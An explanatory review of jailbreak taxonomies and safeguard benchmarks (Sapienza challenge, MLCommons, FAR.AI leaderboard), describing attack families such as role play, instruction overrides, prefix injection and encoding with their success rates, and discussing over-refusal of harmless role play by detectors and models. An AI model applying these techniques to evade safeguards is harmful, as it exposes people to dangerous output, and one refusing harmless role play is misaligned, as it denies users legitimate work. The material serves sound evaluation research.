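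The best evidence in the table that categories can help a defender comes from SmoothLLM, which was designed to stop GCG, an attack whose computed strings tend to break when a few characters change. SmoothLLM caught 81% of the GCG prompts, while Vicuna-7B refused 1%. The gap between them was no larger than 27 percentage points on any other dataset. (Vicuna's 1% is unsurprising if the team optimised the strings against a larger Vicuna model and kept the ones that worked, as in the later benchmark.) But SmoothLLM also flagged 39% of the harmless questions in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, compared with Vicuna's 5%. A company with no reason to expect computed strings would have to accept many false alarms for this protection.

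Newer detectors have similarly uneven results. Chang and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a small Meta classifier that reads only the prompt, and Llama Guard 4, which in their test could flag either the prompt or the reply. PromptGuard caught every attack that used a well-known role-play template and none of those written in Base64. Llama Guard 4 caught 49% of the role-play attacks and all of the Base64 ones. The ranking of the two detectors therefore depends on which attack category is used to compare them.

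### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

BERT seems to have done best in the 2024 benchmark, but it had an advantage because the team had trained it on 60% of the data from all but two of the attack datasets. It caught between 71% and 99% of the attacks in every dataset, although it's far smaller than Llama Guard 2. On the two datasets it wasn't trained on, it caught 94% of the prompts in MaliciousInstruct and 71% of those in ToxicChat, where Llama Guard 2 caught 15%.

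BERT's false positive rate was at most 0.02 on seven of the eight harmless sets and 0.29 on the eighth, the harmless part of XSTest. Those questions deliberately use alarming words, for example by asking how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of them. BERT had apparently learned to associate such words with attacks, and training on other XSTest prompts hadn't corrected this. The 0.29 is a rough estimate because the team kept only a fifth of XSTest's 450 prompts for testing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) similarly tests prompt-injection detectors on 339 harmless prompts that contain trigger words.

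A later IBM benchmark better tests how such classifiers perform on unfamiliar data. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences and trained their own classifiers without any data from nine datasets. BERT's true positive rate fell from 91.7% on familiar datasets to 74.7% on the nine excluded ones. Its false positive rate, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 0.5% to 3%.

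More than half of BERT's alarms were false, although it flagged only 3% of harmless prompts. The new datasets contained 10,327 harmless prompts and only 376 attacks, and BERT flagged roughly 315 of the harmless prompts and 280 of the attacks. Attacks may well be rarer in ordinary chatbot traffic, which would make the share of false alarms higher.

Zizzo and colleagues confirm that performance varies a great deal with the style of attack. They also found that small classifiers like BERT kept up with many larger and more expensive guardrails, even on new datasets, and they offer two explanations. Perhaps the public datasets represent real attacks well enough, in which case small classifiers are a bargain. Or perhaps the larger guardrails do generalise better and the datasets are too limited to show it. (The benchmark is no help in following up the Azure result. It gives the service a true positive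 rate of 0.585 on the familiar datasets and again on the new ones, but 0.264 on the two combined, which can't be right.)

Good evidence supports the pessimistic explanation. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. He measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, as is usual, the AUC for one Llama model was 0.996. When he held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to almost 9%.

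Fomin attributes this to shortcuts. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognises where a prompt comes from can often label it correctly from that alone. A classifier trained only to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. The gap didn't disappear when he looked only at datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts.

This is a problem for any test that uses whole datasets to represent categories of attack, as *Attack Atlas* does. A detector that scores high on GCG prompts may recognise computed strings in general, or only those in the dataset.

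### The Sapienza challenge

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) collected new attacks for *Guarding the Guardrails* instead of reusing existing datasets. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. The researchers recruited 48 students from a Master's course on AI and robotics and gave each two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included drawing out biased statements, obtaining dangerous information and making the model reveal a hidden word. Most of the attacks were in Italian.

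The students produced 1,364 conversations with an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts each, so the study is not limited to single-turn attacks. The team labelled every conversation by hand with all the techniques it contained. They based their three-level taxonomy on earlier ones and refined it using what the students did. Role play, for example, belongs to the impersonation family and has its own subtypes, such as asking the model to act as a different AI with no rules.

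| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or an imaginary setting | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets another instruction against the safety rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model or splits up the task | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Appeals to evidence, authority, emotion or urgency | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
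| Data poisoning | Feeds false premises or bad examples into the conversation, or escalates gradually | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes how the request is written | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access or an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| *Automatic attacks* | Uses ready-made computed strings | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| *No technique* | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

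A conversation can appear in several rows. In total, 185 conversations (13.6%) succeeded. Among techniques used in combination with others, role play was the most common (331 uses), followed by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions (244) and presenting the request as harmless, for instance as research (240). "Prefix injection", which mostly means telling the model how to begin its answer, succeeded in 31.1% of the conversations that used it.

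Every family did better than asking directly, but the order of the families is much less certain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 13% to 23% for data poisoning and about 5.5% to 15% for encoding. Even these are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the conversations were independent, when 48 people wrote all of them. The tasks also varied in difficulty. Students got past an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt 48% of the time, so any technique they used often on that task would look effective.

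Encoding's last place depends partly on how the team counted. The taxonomy lists automatically discovered trigger phrases as a form of encoding, but the team reported attacks that relied on them in a separate row of the results. If no conversation is in both rows, the combined total is 25 successes in 190, or 13%, close to the overall average.

The sample sizes for single techniques are even smaller. Prompts in the "Do Anything Now" style, which combine fiction with goal conflict, worked in 7 of 22 conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues call this the most effective composite strategy once they exclude the arbitrary-restriction task. However, two fewer successes would have lowered its ASR from 32% to 23%.

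The frequencies are useful for showing what people try, information that *Attack Atlas* recommends using but doesn't supply. However, they come from students who had two hours to complete assigned tasks against a weakly protected model. A determined attacker has more time and can copy attacks that worked for others.

### Giving a detector the taxonomy

Giarrusso and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to read the user's side of a conversation and either name a jailbreaking technique or answer "benign". They tested GPT-5 with and without the taxonomy in its instructions. They used only successful attacks, and left out those on the system prompt and hidden word because it's debatable whether such requests are malicious. This left 91 conversations.

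GPT-5 detected 60 of them (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. It detected 58 both times and missed 18 both times. It detected another 13 only with the taxonomy and 2 only without it. If the taxonomy made no difference, a 13-to-2 split or one more uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the taxonomy very probably changed GPT-5's answers on conversations like these.

It's much less clear that GPT-5 became better at telling attacks from ordinary conversations. All 91 conversations were attacks, so the experiment couldn't measure a false positive rate. A long list of ways users deceive models might have raised the detection rate just by making GPT-5 more suspicious of everyone. The experiment also had no control in which GPT-5 received a general warning of similar length. Because the team had refined the taxonomy on attacks from the same challenge, it may fit these conversations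 better than it would fit new ones.

A second experiment gives some reason to suspect that greater vigilance explains part of the gain. GPT-5 now read both sides of each conversation up to the model's last reply, and had to name the techniques in it. The measure was recall, the share of the human labels that GPT-5 also found. The taxonomy raised recall from 0.22 to 0.26 for families, from 0.14 to 0.20 for techniques and from 0.17 to 0.23 for subtypes. Even with the full list of categories in front of it, GPT-5 missed about three quarters of the family labels. If it detected more attacks because it understood how they worked, one would expect it to name them better than this. (The human labels could be at fault too, as many techniques overlap.)

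### Harmless role-play

Giarrusso and colleagues consider false positives less serious than missed attacks, because a false positive only blocks a harmless prompt. Such blocks could be a serious problem for a company whose customers write fiction or practise job interviews with a chatbot. Role play was the most common technique in the Sapienza challenge, but it is also a normal way to use a language model. Rawat and colleagues warn that a guardrail sensitive to every prompt that resembles an attack, including harmless role play, will refuse too much.

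Their benchmark provides little evidence of how large this drawback is. One of its harmless datasets, Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, consists largely of role-play instructions, and BERT flagged none of them. But only about 30 of the dataset's roughly 150 prompts were left for the test, and BERT had trained on most of the others.

Chang and colleagues provide a better test of category knowledge because they also measured false positives. Their guardrail uses a language model to check whether a prompt follows any of the attack strategies summarized from 30 research papers. It also compares the prompt with about 2,400 stored attacks. The summaries alone caught most kinds of attack in the test. They worked less well on TAP and a related method, PAIR, which both rewrite their prompts repeatedly. The stored examples were more useful against these two. This supports the idea that descriptions of techniques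 help detection, although the summaries covered several of the attacks in the test.

The complete guardrail flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Only 100 of the 1,000 prompts were role-play, but both of the false alarms that Chang and colleagues print are role-play prompts. If all 16 were, the false positive rate for harmless role-play would be 16%, ten times the published average. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), the more cautious detector also raised more false alarms. Llama Guard stopped more attacks than two more permissive detectors but rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while the other two rejected one and three.

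In one of the two, the user asked the model to be a travel guide and plan a day in Rome. The request resembled a stored "jailbreak" from Shen and colleagues' collection, but the part of that prompt that Chang and colleagues quote is an ordinary request for a travel itinerary. If the collection contains many such prompts, some of Llama Guard 2's apparent failures on it in the 2024 benchmark were correct decisions.

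## MLCommons Jailbreak 0.7: a taxonomy built for a benchmark

IBM's researchers tested detectors on existing public datasets, so they had no data for two of their five families. MLCommons, an association of companies and universities that develops shared benchmarks, had a similar problem with its first jailbreak benchmark, so it built a taxonomy to decide which attacks the next one should contain.

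The project has had three releases. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presented a draft benchmark, v0.5, in October 2025. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) introduced the taxonomy as v0.7 in February 2026, with a testing method but no scores. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) presented the first full benchmark to use the taxonomy in October 2026, with results for eight models. Carsten Maple of the University of Warwick is the first author of both 2026 papers.

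### Convincing an auditor

In the v0.7 paper, Maple and colleagues claim that nobody can defend a jailbreak benchmark to an auditor unless a taxonomy governs which attacks it contains. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot resisted 90% of jailbreaks. An auditor will want to know which jailbreaks the company tried, why it chose them and what it left out. If the company just collected prompts from the internet, it has no good answer. Informal collections tend to contain mostly famous styles, such as role play, and few of the less visible ones. If the score rises to 95% the following year, the auditor also can't tell whether the model improved or the mix of attacks changed.

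The argument shows that a benchmark needs a stated rule for choosing attacks. A taxonomy can supply one, but two careful teams could categorize the same attacks differently, sample evenly from their own categories, and get different scores for the same model. An auditor could confirm that each team followed its rule and still not know which score better estimates the model's robustness.

### The six requirements

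Maple and colleagues set six requirements for a taxonomy that has to run a benchmark, each meant to prevent a particular failure.

*Prompt-only scope* limits the taxonomy to attacks that manipulate a single prompt while the model is in use. If a benchmark also included poisoned training data and exploits of a tool's interface, testers could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt or from the system around it. MLCommons had some reason to worry about this, because it described v0.5 as limited to single-turn interactions but also listed "multi-turn setups" among the things the v0.5 attack generator could produce.

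*Mechanism first* means that the top level of the tree groups attacks by how they get past safeguards, regardless of the harm they aim at or the part of the system they affect. If a benchmark instead groups attacks by an outcome such as "policy evasion", encoded requests and reworded requests fall into the same category, and a developer can't see which defence failed.

*Deterministic assignment* means that each prompt belongs to exactly one leaf of the taxonomy, and independent annotators should all choose the same leaf. When a prompt counts in several categories, the benchmark appears to cover more than it does, and its category scores are hard to compare between releases.

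*Consistent splitting* allows only one criterion at each branching point. If one branch is defined by intent and another at the same level by format, a new attack may fit both. The overlapping *Attack Atlas* families have this problem.

*Executable definitions* tie each category to concrete prompts that a tester can run. Maple and colleagues give "indirect reasoning abuse" as an example of a label too abstract to turn into a test.

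The sixth requirement, *coverage of the major families*, is meant to stop a benchmark from concentrating on, say, role play and omitting attacks that cause many real failures. It lists translation among the strategies to include, but the paper's scope statement excludes multilingual and cross-lingual attacks, so the taxonomy does not fully meet the requirement.

Maple and colleagues also scored eight earlier prompt-focused taxonomies against their six requirements. None met more than three, and HackAPrompt met two. Their own taxonomy met all six, which is unsurprising because the same team wrote the requirements and did the scoring. The comparison doesn't include *Attack Atlas*.

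### The tree and how the team built it

The taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves.

| Family | Category | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Plain perturbations | Edits the wording by hand but keeps the meaning |
| Perturbation | Transfer perturbations | Uses changes designed to work on many prompts or models |
| Encoding abuse | Encoding and Unicode tricks | Puts the request in a code, or inserts invisible characters |
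| Encoding abuse | Wrappers and schemas | Places the request inside a rigid format, such as a data file |
| Overt carriers | Direct overrides | Orders the model to ignore its instructions |
| Overt carriers | Role play and templates | Gives the model a persona or a ready-made set of rules |
| Composition and ordering | Content framing and deception | Surrounds the request with harmless context |
| Composition and ordering | Fragment assembly | Splits the request into pieces for the model to combine |

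The leaves are finer divisions. For example, plain perturbations divide into edits to individual characters and rewording of phrases or sentences, and transfer perturbations divide into computed trigger strings and automated paraphrases.

Maple and colleagues adapted their procedure from information systems research, which has a substantial literature on how to construct taxonomies. They first decided that every branch would be defined by how the attacker manipulates a single prompt. They then searched academic databases and public lists of attacks for the years 2015 to 2025 and kept sources that described a reusable attack in enough detail to classify. The team can also add a suddenly prominent attack outside this search if they agree that press coverage, uptake among practitioners or interest from standards bodies justifies it.

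They drafted a tree of categories from existing knowledge and tried to place every collected attack in it. When an attack fitted two leaves or none, they first tightened the definitions, and split or merged categories only if that failed. After each change, they reclassified the whole collection.

They set stopping rules in advance, so that the process wouldn't end just because everyone was tired of it. The tree counts as finished when a full round meets these conditions:

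- no new top-level branch is necessary;
- no category needs splitting or merging;
- no two categories describe the same mechanism;
- every leaf and every major branch has at least one real attack;
- every collected attack has exactly one leaf.

The team also has to judge whether the tree is small enough to use and whether its distinctions make sense to practitioners. Later releases may add leaves but should not change what existing branches mean, or scores from different years would not be comparable.

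These rules are sensible, but they test the tree mainly against attacks the team already had, and at least one doubtful split remains. Maple and colleagues write that "membership depends solely on the observable properties of the prompt", but they distinguish plain perturbations, made by hand for one occasion, from transfer perturbations, developed for reuse. An annotator who sees only a reworded request can't know which kind it is. *Attack Atlas* has the same problem with its specialized tokens. This matters less to benchmark builders, who know how they produced their own prompts.

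Even 17 leaves allow far more prompts than anyone can run, so v0.7 sorts attacks into three tiers. Tier 1 is a representative subset, and only its results count towards the published benchmark. The team chooses this subset using the taxonomy and published evidence, and tries to balance breadth against implementation quality. Tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research and later expansion.

### One prompt, one leaf

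Compound attacks are the obvious challenge to deterministic assignment, and they are common, as the HackAPrompt data showed. In the Sapienza challenge, going by the counts that Giarrusso and colleagues published, conversations that used any technique had about 1.9 family labels each. (A conversation could contain several adversarial prompts, so individual prompts may have been less mixed.)

Maple and colleagues say an annotator should classify a compound prompt by its dominant mechanism. If no mechanism clearly dominates, the prompt is outside the taxonomy for now. They list compound attacks as future work.

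It isn't clear how an annotator would find the dominant mechanism. If a role play asks for its answer as a data file, both techniques are visible in the text, but the text doesn't show which one dominates. Elsewhere the paper tells annotators to use the primary mechanism by which the unsafe request gets past the safeguards, but finding out which technique causes this takes an experiment. In an invented example, the full prompt succeeds 40% of the time against one model, the role play alone 35% and the data format alone 5%, so role play dominates. If the role play alone succeeds 5% of the time against another model and the data format alone 35%, the same prompt belongs on a different leaf.

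Leaving out the unclear cases also weakens the last stopping rule, because a team that sets aside prompts with no clear leaf can more easily assign each remaining prompt to exactly one leaf.

The rule is much more reasonable for building a benchmark than for sorting attacks found in the wild. A benchmark builder applies a known transformation to a plain request, so she can label the result by that transformation without studying the finished prompt. Someone classifying a company's logs of real attacks would probably have to guess or discard many of them. The v1.0 paper reports how well people agreed on whether a model's reply was unsafe, but not how well they agreed on which leaf of the taxonomy an attack belonged to.

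Because of the rule, a benchmark can miss techniques that fail separately but succeed when combined. An auditor who saw good scores for role play and for data formats could not tell from those scores that an attack combining the two might succeed.

### What v0.7 excludes

Maple and colleagues explicitly exclude multi-turn attacks from the taxonomy because these depend on the conversation so far and on an attacker who adapts, which makes them difficult to label and repeat. A good single-turn score may not predict how well a model resists multi-turn attacks. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the ranking of 15 closed models changed with the kind of attack used.

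Indirect prompt injection is also out of scope, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a company's email assistant will obey instructions hidden in a message. It also excludes attacks on training, such as poisoned data, and weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure, such as faulty authentication. The last two exclusions seem easy to justify, because such attacks need quite different tests.

The last exclusion, "social-engineering-dominant attacks", sounds much more serious. Role play and persuasion were both common in the Sapienza challenge, so a jailbreak benchmark without either would omit much of what people try.

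The excluded category is narrower than its name suggests, however. It covers only strategies that work mainly by deceiving *people*, such as a phishing campaign that depends on what a user does next. Role play aimed at the model is still in scope and has its own category.

Persuasion aimed at the model is harder to place. Giarrusso and colleagues list techniques such as false urgency and a threat to sue the model's developer if it refuses. These work through the prompt, so the definition doesn't exclude them. But they involve no rewording, code, persona or command to ignore instructions, so the best remaining fit is probably content framing and deception. A tester could easily put them under social engineering and drop them, especially since the paper's summary of its scope says only that it omits attacks relying "primarily on social engineering". Dropping them would remove a family whose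 ASR in the Sapienza challenge was slightly above average.

### The same request with and without an attack

An ASR of 25% is alarming if the model refuses nearly every plain request, but much less informative if it already answers 20% of them. MLCommons therefore tests each request twice. The tester first sends a seed prompt, a hazardous request in plain words, and a judge labels the reply violating or non-violating. The tester then applies an attack to the same seed and sends the result in a fresh conversation, and the same judge labels the new reply. The judge can consult the original seed, which helps when the attack has disguised the request.

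The seeds come from AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, which sorts hazards into twelve categories. Goel and colleagues call the difference between the two results the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe rate at baseline − safe rate under attack

The safe rate is the share of replies that the judge labels non-violating. In a hypothetical example, a tester applies three attacks to each of 100 seeds.

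| | Safe at baseline | Safe under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 of 100 (92%) | 222 of 300 (74%) | 18 points |
| Model B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 201 of 300 (67%) | 3 points |

Model B has the smaller resilience gap but is less safe in both conditions, so a company that chose by the gap alone would choose the worse model.

The gap is also a net figure. If each reply to an attack is compared with the reply to its seed, then

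resilience gap = share that went from safe to unsafe − share that went from unsafe to safe

An attack can make a reply safer if, for instance, the model misreads an encoded prompt or a familiar jailbreak template triggers a refusal. If attacks turned 10% of the replies unsafe and another 10% safe, the gap would be zero despite the new unsafe replies. A negative gap means that more replies became safe than unsafe.

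### The draft results of October 2025

MLCommons tested 39 models for v0.5, and all of them scored lower under attack than at baseline. Text-to-text models scored an average of 19.8 points lower. Even at baseline, none of the text-to-text models on MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, has the top safety grade, "Excellent", and three have the next one, "Very Good".

Chance is very unlikely to explain 39 results in the same direction, but a faulty judge could. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies to plain prompts and 12% of safe replies to attacks, a model that always responds safely will show a gap of 10 points. Replies to attacks are often harder to judge, since they may be in code or take the form of a story. MLCommons said at the time that its judge's error rates were "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". It also didn't name the models, so outsiders couldn't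 repeat the tests on them.

The result is still good evidence that known jailbreaks weaken many models, as other studies had already found, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect.

### Version 1.0

Goel and colleagues had planned v1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. When it appeared in October, it used the v0.7 taxonomy unchanged, but the attacks, seeds, models and judge were new. MLCommons named the models this time. They are all open-weight, partly because the terms of service for closed models may prohibit adversarial testing.

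Across the eight models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The earlier gap was 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress in safety, because so much else had changed.

The average also hides a large difference between models. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the v0.5 figure. The five larger ones had a mean gap of roughly zero, assuming the overall average weights every model equally. Three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than at baseline, so not all of these eight models followed the pattern found in all 39 models in v0.5.

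Maple and colleagues can't yet say why. The larger models may have failed to interpret some disguised requests, or the judge some disguised answers. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. That would produce a good resilience score, but the models might also refuse harmless role play. A tester could check by applying the same attacks to harmless requests, and MLCommons says it may separate the two kinds of refusal in future work.

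The comparison by size depends heavily on how one model is classified. MLCommons separates small models from large ones at 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B is right next to that cutoff. If Gemma counted as small, the small models' average gap would fall from about 21 points to below 16.

#### Results by type of attack

Role play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation produced them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, only slightly above the baseline.

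These differences are the best support so far for using a taxonomy to choose attacks. If encoding tricks work 13% of the time, about 33% of these models' replies would be unsafe on a benchmark with nine role-play prompts for every encoded one, compared with about 15% on a benchmark with the opposite mix. Someone who didn't know the mix could easily mistake the difference for a change in safety.

It's less certain that the figures describe whole categories. The team ran twelve attacks and reported eleven, so the results cover at most eleven of the 17 leaves. At least five of the seven reported categories rest on one or two attacks. The team also chose each attack's settings because they had high success rates on three development models. One of these, a small Qwen model, later turned out to be among the eight models tested, and it had also helped generate one of the attacks. Maple and colleagues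 disclose this and say it may exaggerate that model's gap.

The team left out the twelfth attack, which belonged to content framing and deception, because of a problem with the judge. Persuasion aimed at the model would most naturally fall in that category, so v1.0 has no result for it, even if the taxonomy allows for it in principle.

#### Results by hazard

The share of unsafe replies rose most for violent crimes, from 1.56% to 16.67%, and indiscriminate weapons, from 3.65% to 17.85%. It fell for sexual content, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks have the most refusals to overturn in the hazard categories where models most reliably refuse plainly worded requests.

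Each hazard's baseline comes from only 192 replies (24 seeds on eight models), so a rate of 1.56% means three unsafe replies. The baselines also depend on how the team chose the seeds. It ran about 12,000 prompts from AILuminate's public practice set on twelve models and kept those that drew at least two unsafe replies. From these it favoured prompts that most models handled safely, and two reviewers chose the final 24 for each hazard. This makes sense for finding hazardous requests that models usually refuse, but the baseline rates don't show how often models respond unsafely to hazardous requests in general.

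#### Judge errors and the auditor's view

Maple and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 859 replies. Nine people labelled the first 40, with an agreement score of 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, and one person labelled the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark's own replies. If u is the true share of unsafe replies, a judge with these rates would flag

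0.836u + 0.379(1 − u)

of them. This is 37.9% when every reply is safe, and more when some aren't. But the judge flagged only 11.08% of the replies at baseline and 18.65% under attack. Either it made far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than on the labelled set, or the paper describes the error rates incorrectly. In both cases, nobody can use the published rates to work out how far the judge distorted the 7.57-point gap.

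In February, Maple and colleagues had said they published no scores with v0.7 because the judging was unreliable. They wrote that a judge can be accurate overall and still often misjudge particular kinds of attack, and that the next benchmark should assess the judge separately for each attack family. The v1.0 paper reports only overall error rates. MLCommons plans a larger set of human labels and a redesigned judge for v1.1.

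MLCommons also keeps the attacks secret, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training models on the test. Anyone can read the taxonomy and see which categories v1.0 reports, but an auditor needs authorisation from MLCommons to check whether the attacks belong in those categories.

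## FAR.AI's minimal standard: a list of known techniques as a safeguard test

A company can know a model's benchmark score without knowing how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report by the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

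In July 2026 FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to withstand jailbreak techniques that are already easy to find. It also launched the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks commercial models by how well they do this. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) explains the standard and the tests behind the ranking. According to the paper, passing doesn't make a model secure, but failing means that its developer has left out defences that competitors already use.

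### A list of parts

The taxonomy contains 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues took most of these from papers, code repositories, forums and chat groups, and developed a few themselves. They usually rewrote published prompts instead of copying them, because developers tend to block widely circulated prompts.

FAR.AI groups techniques by their function in a finished attack, whereas *Attack Atlas* groups attacks by what they look like. The examples below again use the publisher's chatbot that must not name the murderer.

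| Role | Techniques | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the request | A plot summary with a blank for the murderer's name |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure | A claim to be the book's editor |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the content | The request written in a simple code |
| Follow-up | 6 | Continues after the first reply | A standard request for more detail |

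Every attack has one core strategy, and the tester can add parts from the other groups. This suits compound attacks much better than the MLCommons rule of one leaf per prompt, because the tester records every part instead of deciding which one dominates. Compound attacks matter most here, since almost none of the techniques work alone, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave.

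Some of the techniques alter the system prompt or invent earlier turns of the conversation, which generally requires access to the model through its API rather than an ordinary chatbot. An attack with a follow-up takes two messages, but the second is the same whatever the model replies, so the attacker isn't adapting.

### Too many combinations to try

Suppose a shorter list has two core strategies, three augmentations, two transformations and one follow-up. The tester picks a core strategy (2 options), includes or omits each augmentation (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), applies one transformation or none (3), and sends the follow-up or doesn't (2):

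2 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 96

Eight techniques already give 96 attacks, and a fourth augmentation would double that to 192. The same calculation for FAR.AI's list gives

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion

Many of these combinations aren't valid, but Timm and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions are. Testing even 100 million of them with 360 requests on four models would take 144 billion prompts.

They therefore tested two samples of attacks. A program assembled 1,000, split about evenly among the core strategies, and chose the other parts at random. An experienced red-teamer then specified another 500, split the same way, but chose parts that tend to work in practice.

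The random sample can be used to estimate how common successful attacks are. If 5% of the attacks in the space work, about 50 of the 1,000 should. If none of the 1,000 works, the share is probably below 0.3%, because at exactly 0.3% the chance of 1,000 failures is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. That result wouldn't rule out working attacks, since 0.3% of 100 million is still 300,000.

Random sampling also helps measure what each part of a compound attack contributes, which the "mixed technique" label in *Attack Atlas* doesn't show. Timm and colleagues compare the ASR of the random attacks that include a technique with the ASR of those that don't. Because the program chose the parts independently, other techniques should be about equally common in both groups. The comparison would be much less reliable in the expert's sample, since experts tend to combine their favourite techniques. Even with random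 sampling, the comparison averages over many combinations, so it could miss a technique that helps in only one of them.

### The three-stage funnel

The 360 requests cover five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for specialised technical information without stating a purpose, and the other half state a harmful purpose. Running all 1,500 attacks on every request against four models would take 2.16 million prompts, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks first.

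1. They try each attack on 8 requests per domain. It advances, for that model and domain, if it works on at least 4.
2. They try the surviving attacks on 24 new requests, and an attack advances if it works on at least 12.
3. They try the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that works on at least 54 of them (75%) counts as a universal jailbreak.

"Universal" therefore means reliable within one domain. The attack doesn't have to work in the other domains or on any other model.

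The first stage takes 240,000 prompts, a ninth of the full number, and should lose few good attacks. An attack with an independent 75% chance of working on each request will pass this stage about 97% of the time, and one with a 20% chance will pass about 6% of the time. The low threshold makes sense because losing a strong attack is worse than running some extra prompts on a weak one.

The judge is a bigger problem. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each reply on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much it included from a checklist of harmful content for that request. A reply had to pass on all three to count as a jailbreak. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the judge missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies.

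Together with the 75% threshold, this makes the test very strict about what counts as a jailbreak. If the judge's errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to get a score of 75%:

0.764 × 0.98 + 0.023 × 0.02 ≈ 0.75

In biology the judge missed 20 of 60 jailbreaks. If such errors were spread evenly, even a perfect attack would be expected to score only 67%. They can't be that even, because Grok 4.3, an older model, yielded ten universal jailbreaks in biology. But the published counts are probably too low.

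Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models. However, they could calculate a miss rate only for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The final human labels for 200 replies from older Anthropic and OpenAI models included no jailbreaks, so there were none for the judge to miss. Labellers had first marked five of these replies as jailbreaks, but reviewers reversed all five in a blind second round. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the judge didn't miss many successful attacks on those two developers' models.

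### Two models held and two didn't

FAR.AI ran the final tests in June and July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

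These figures count attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

Plain requests rarely worked on any of the four models. Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, and none of the other models complied with more than one. These models illustrate why Maple and colleagues treat safety on plain requests and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties.

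The expert's attacks succeeded 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for the random attacks. But both samples gave nearly the same ranking of which combinations of model and domain were weakest, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The expert mostly found more attacks that worked on the same weak combinations. The expert also deliberately reused techniques that had worked well before, so many of the 385 jailbreaks must be similar to one another and shouldn't be counted as separate weaknesses.

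Biology was an exception: the random search found no universal jailbreak there for Grok 4.5 or Gemini. The judge may have contributed, but filters are probably the main reason. All four providers blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model generated anything, while Gemini's provider blocked almost none of the plain requests about explosives. Gleave explained in the Cognitive Revolution interview that developers started with biology, and that harmful requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones there than in chemistry.

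The change from Grok 4.3 to its successor, Grok 4.5, was also uneven. The number of universal jailbreaks fell from ten to zero in biology, but stayed about the same or rose in each of the other domains.

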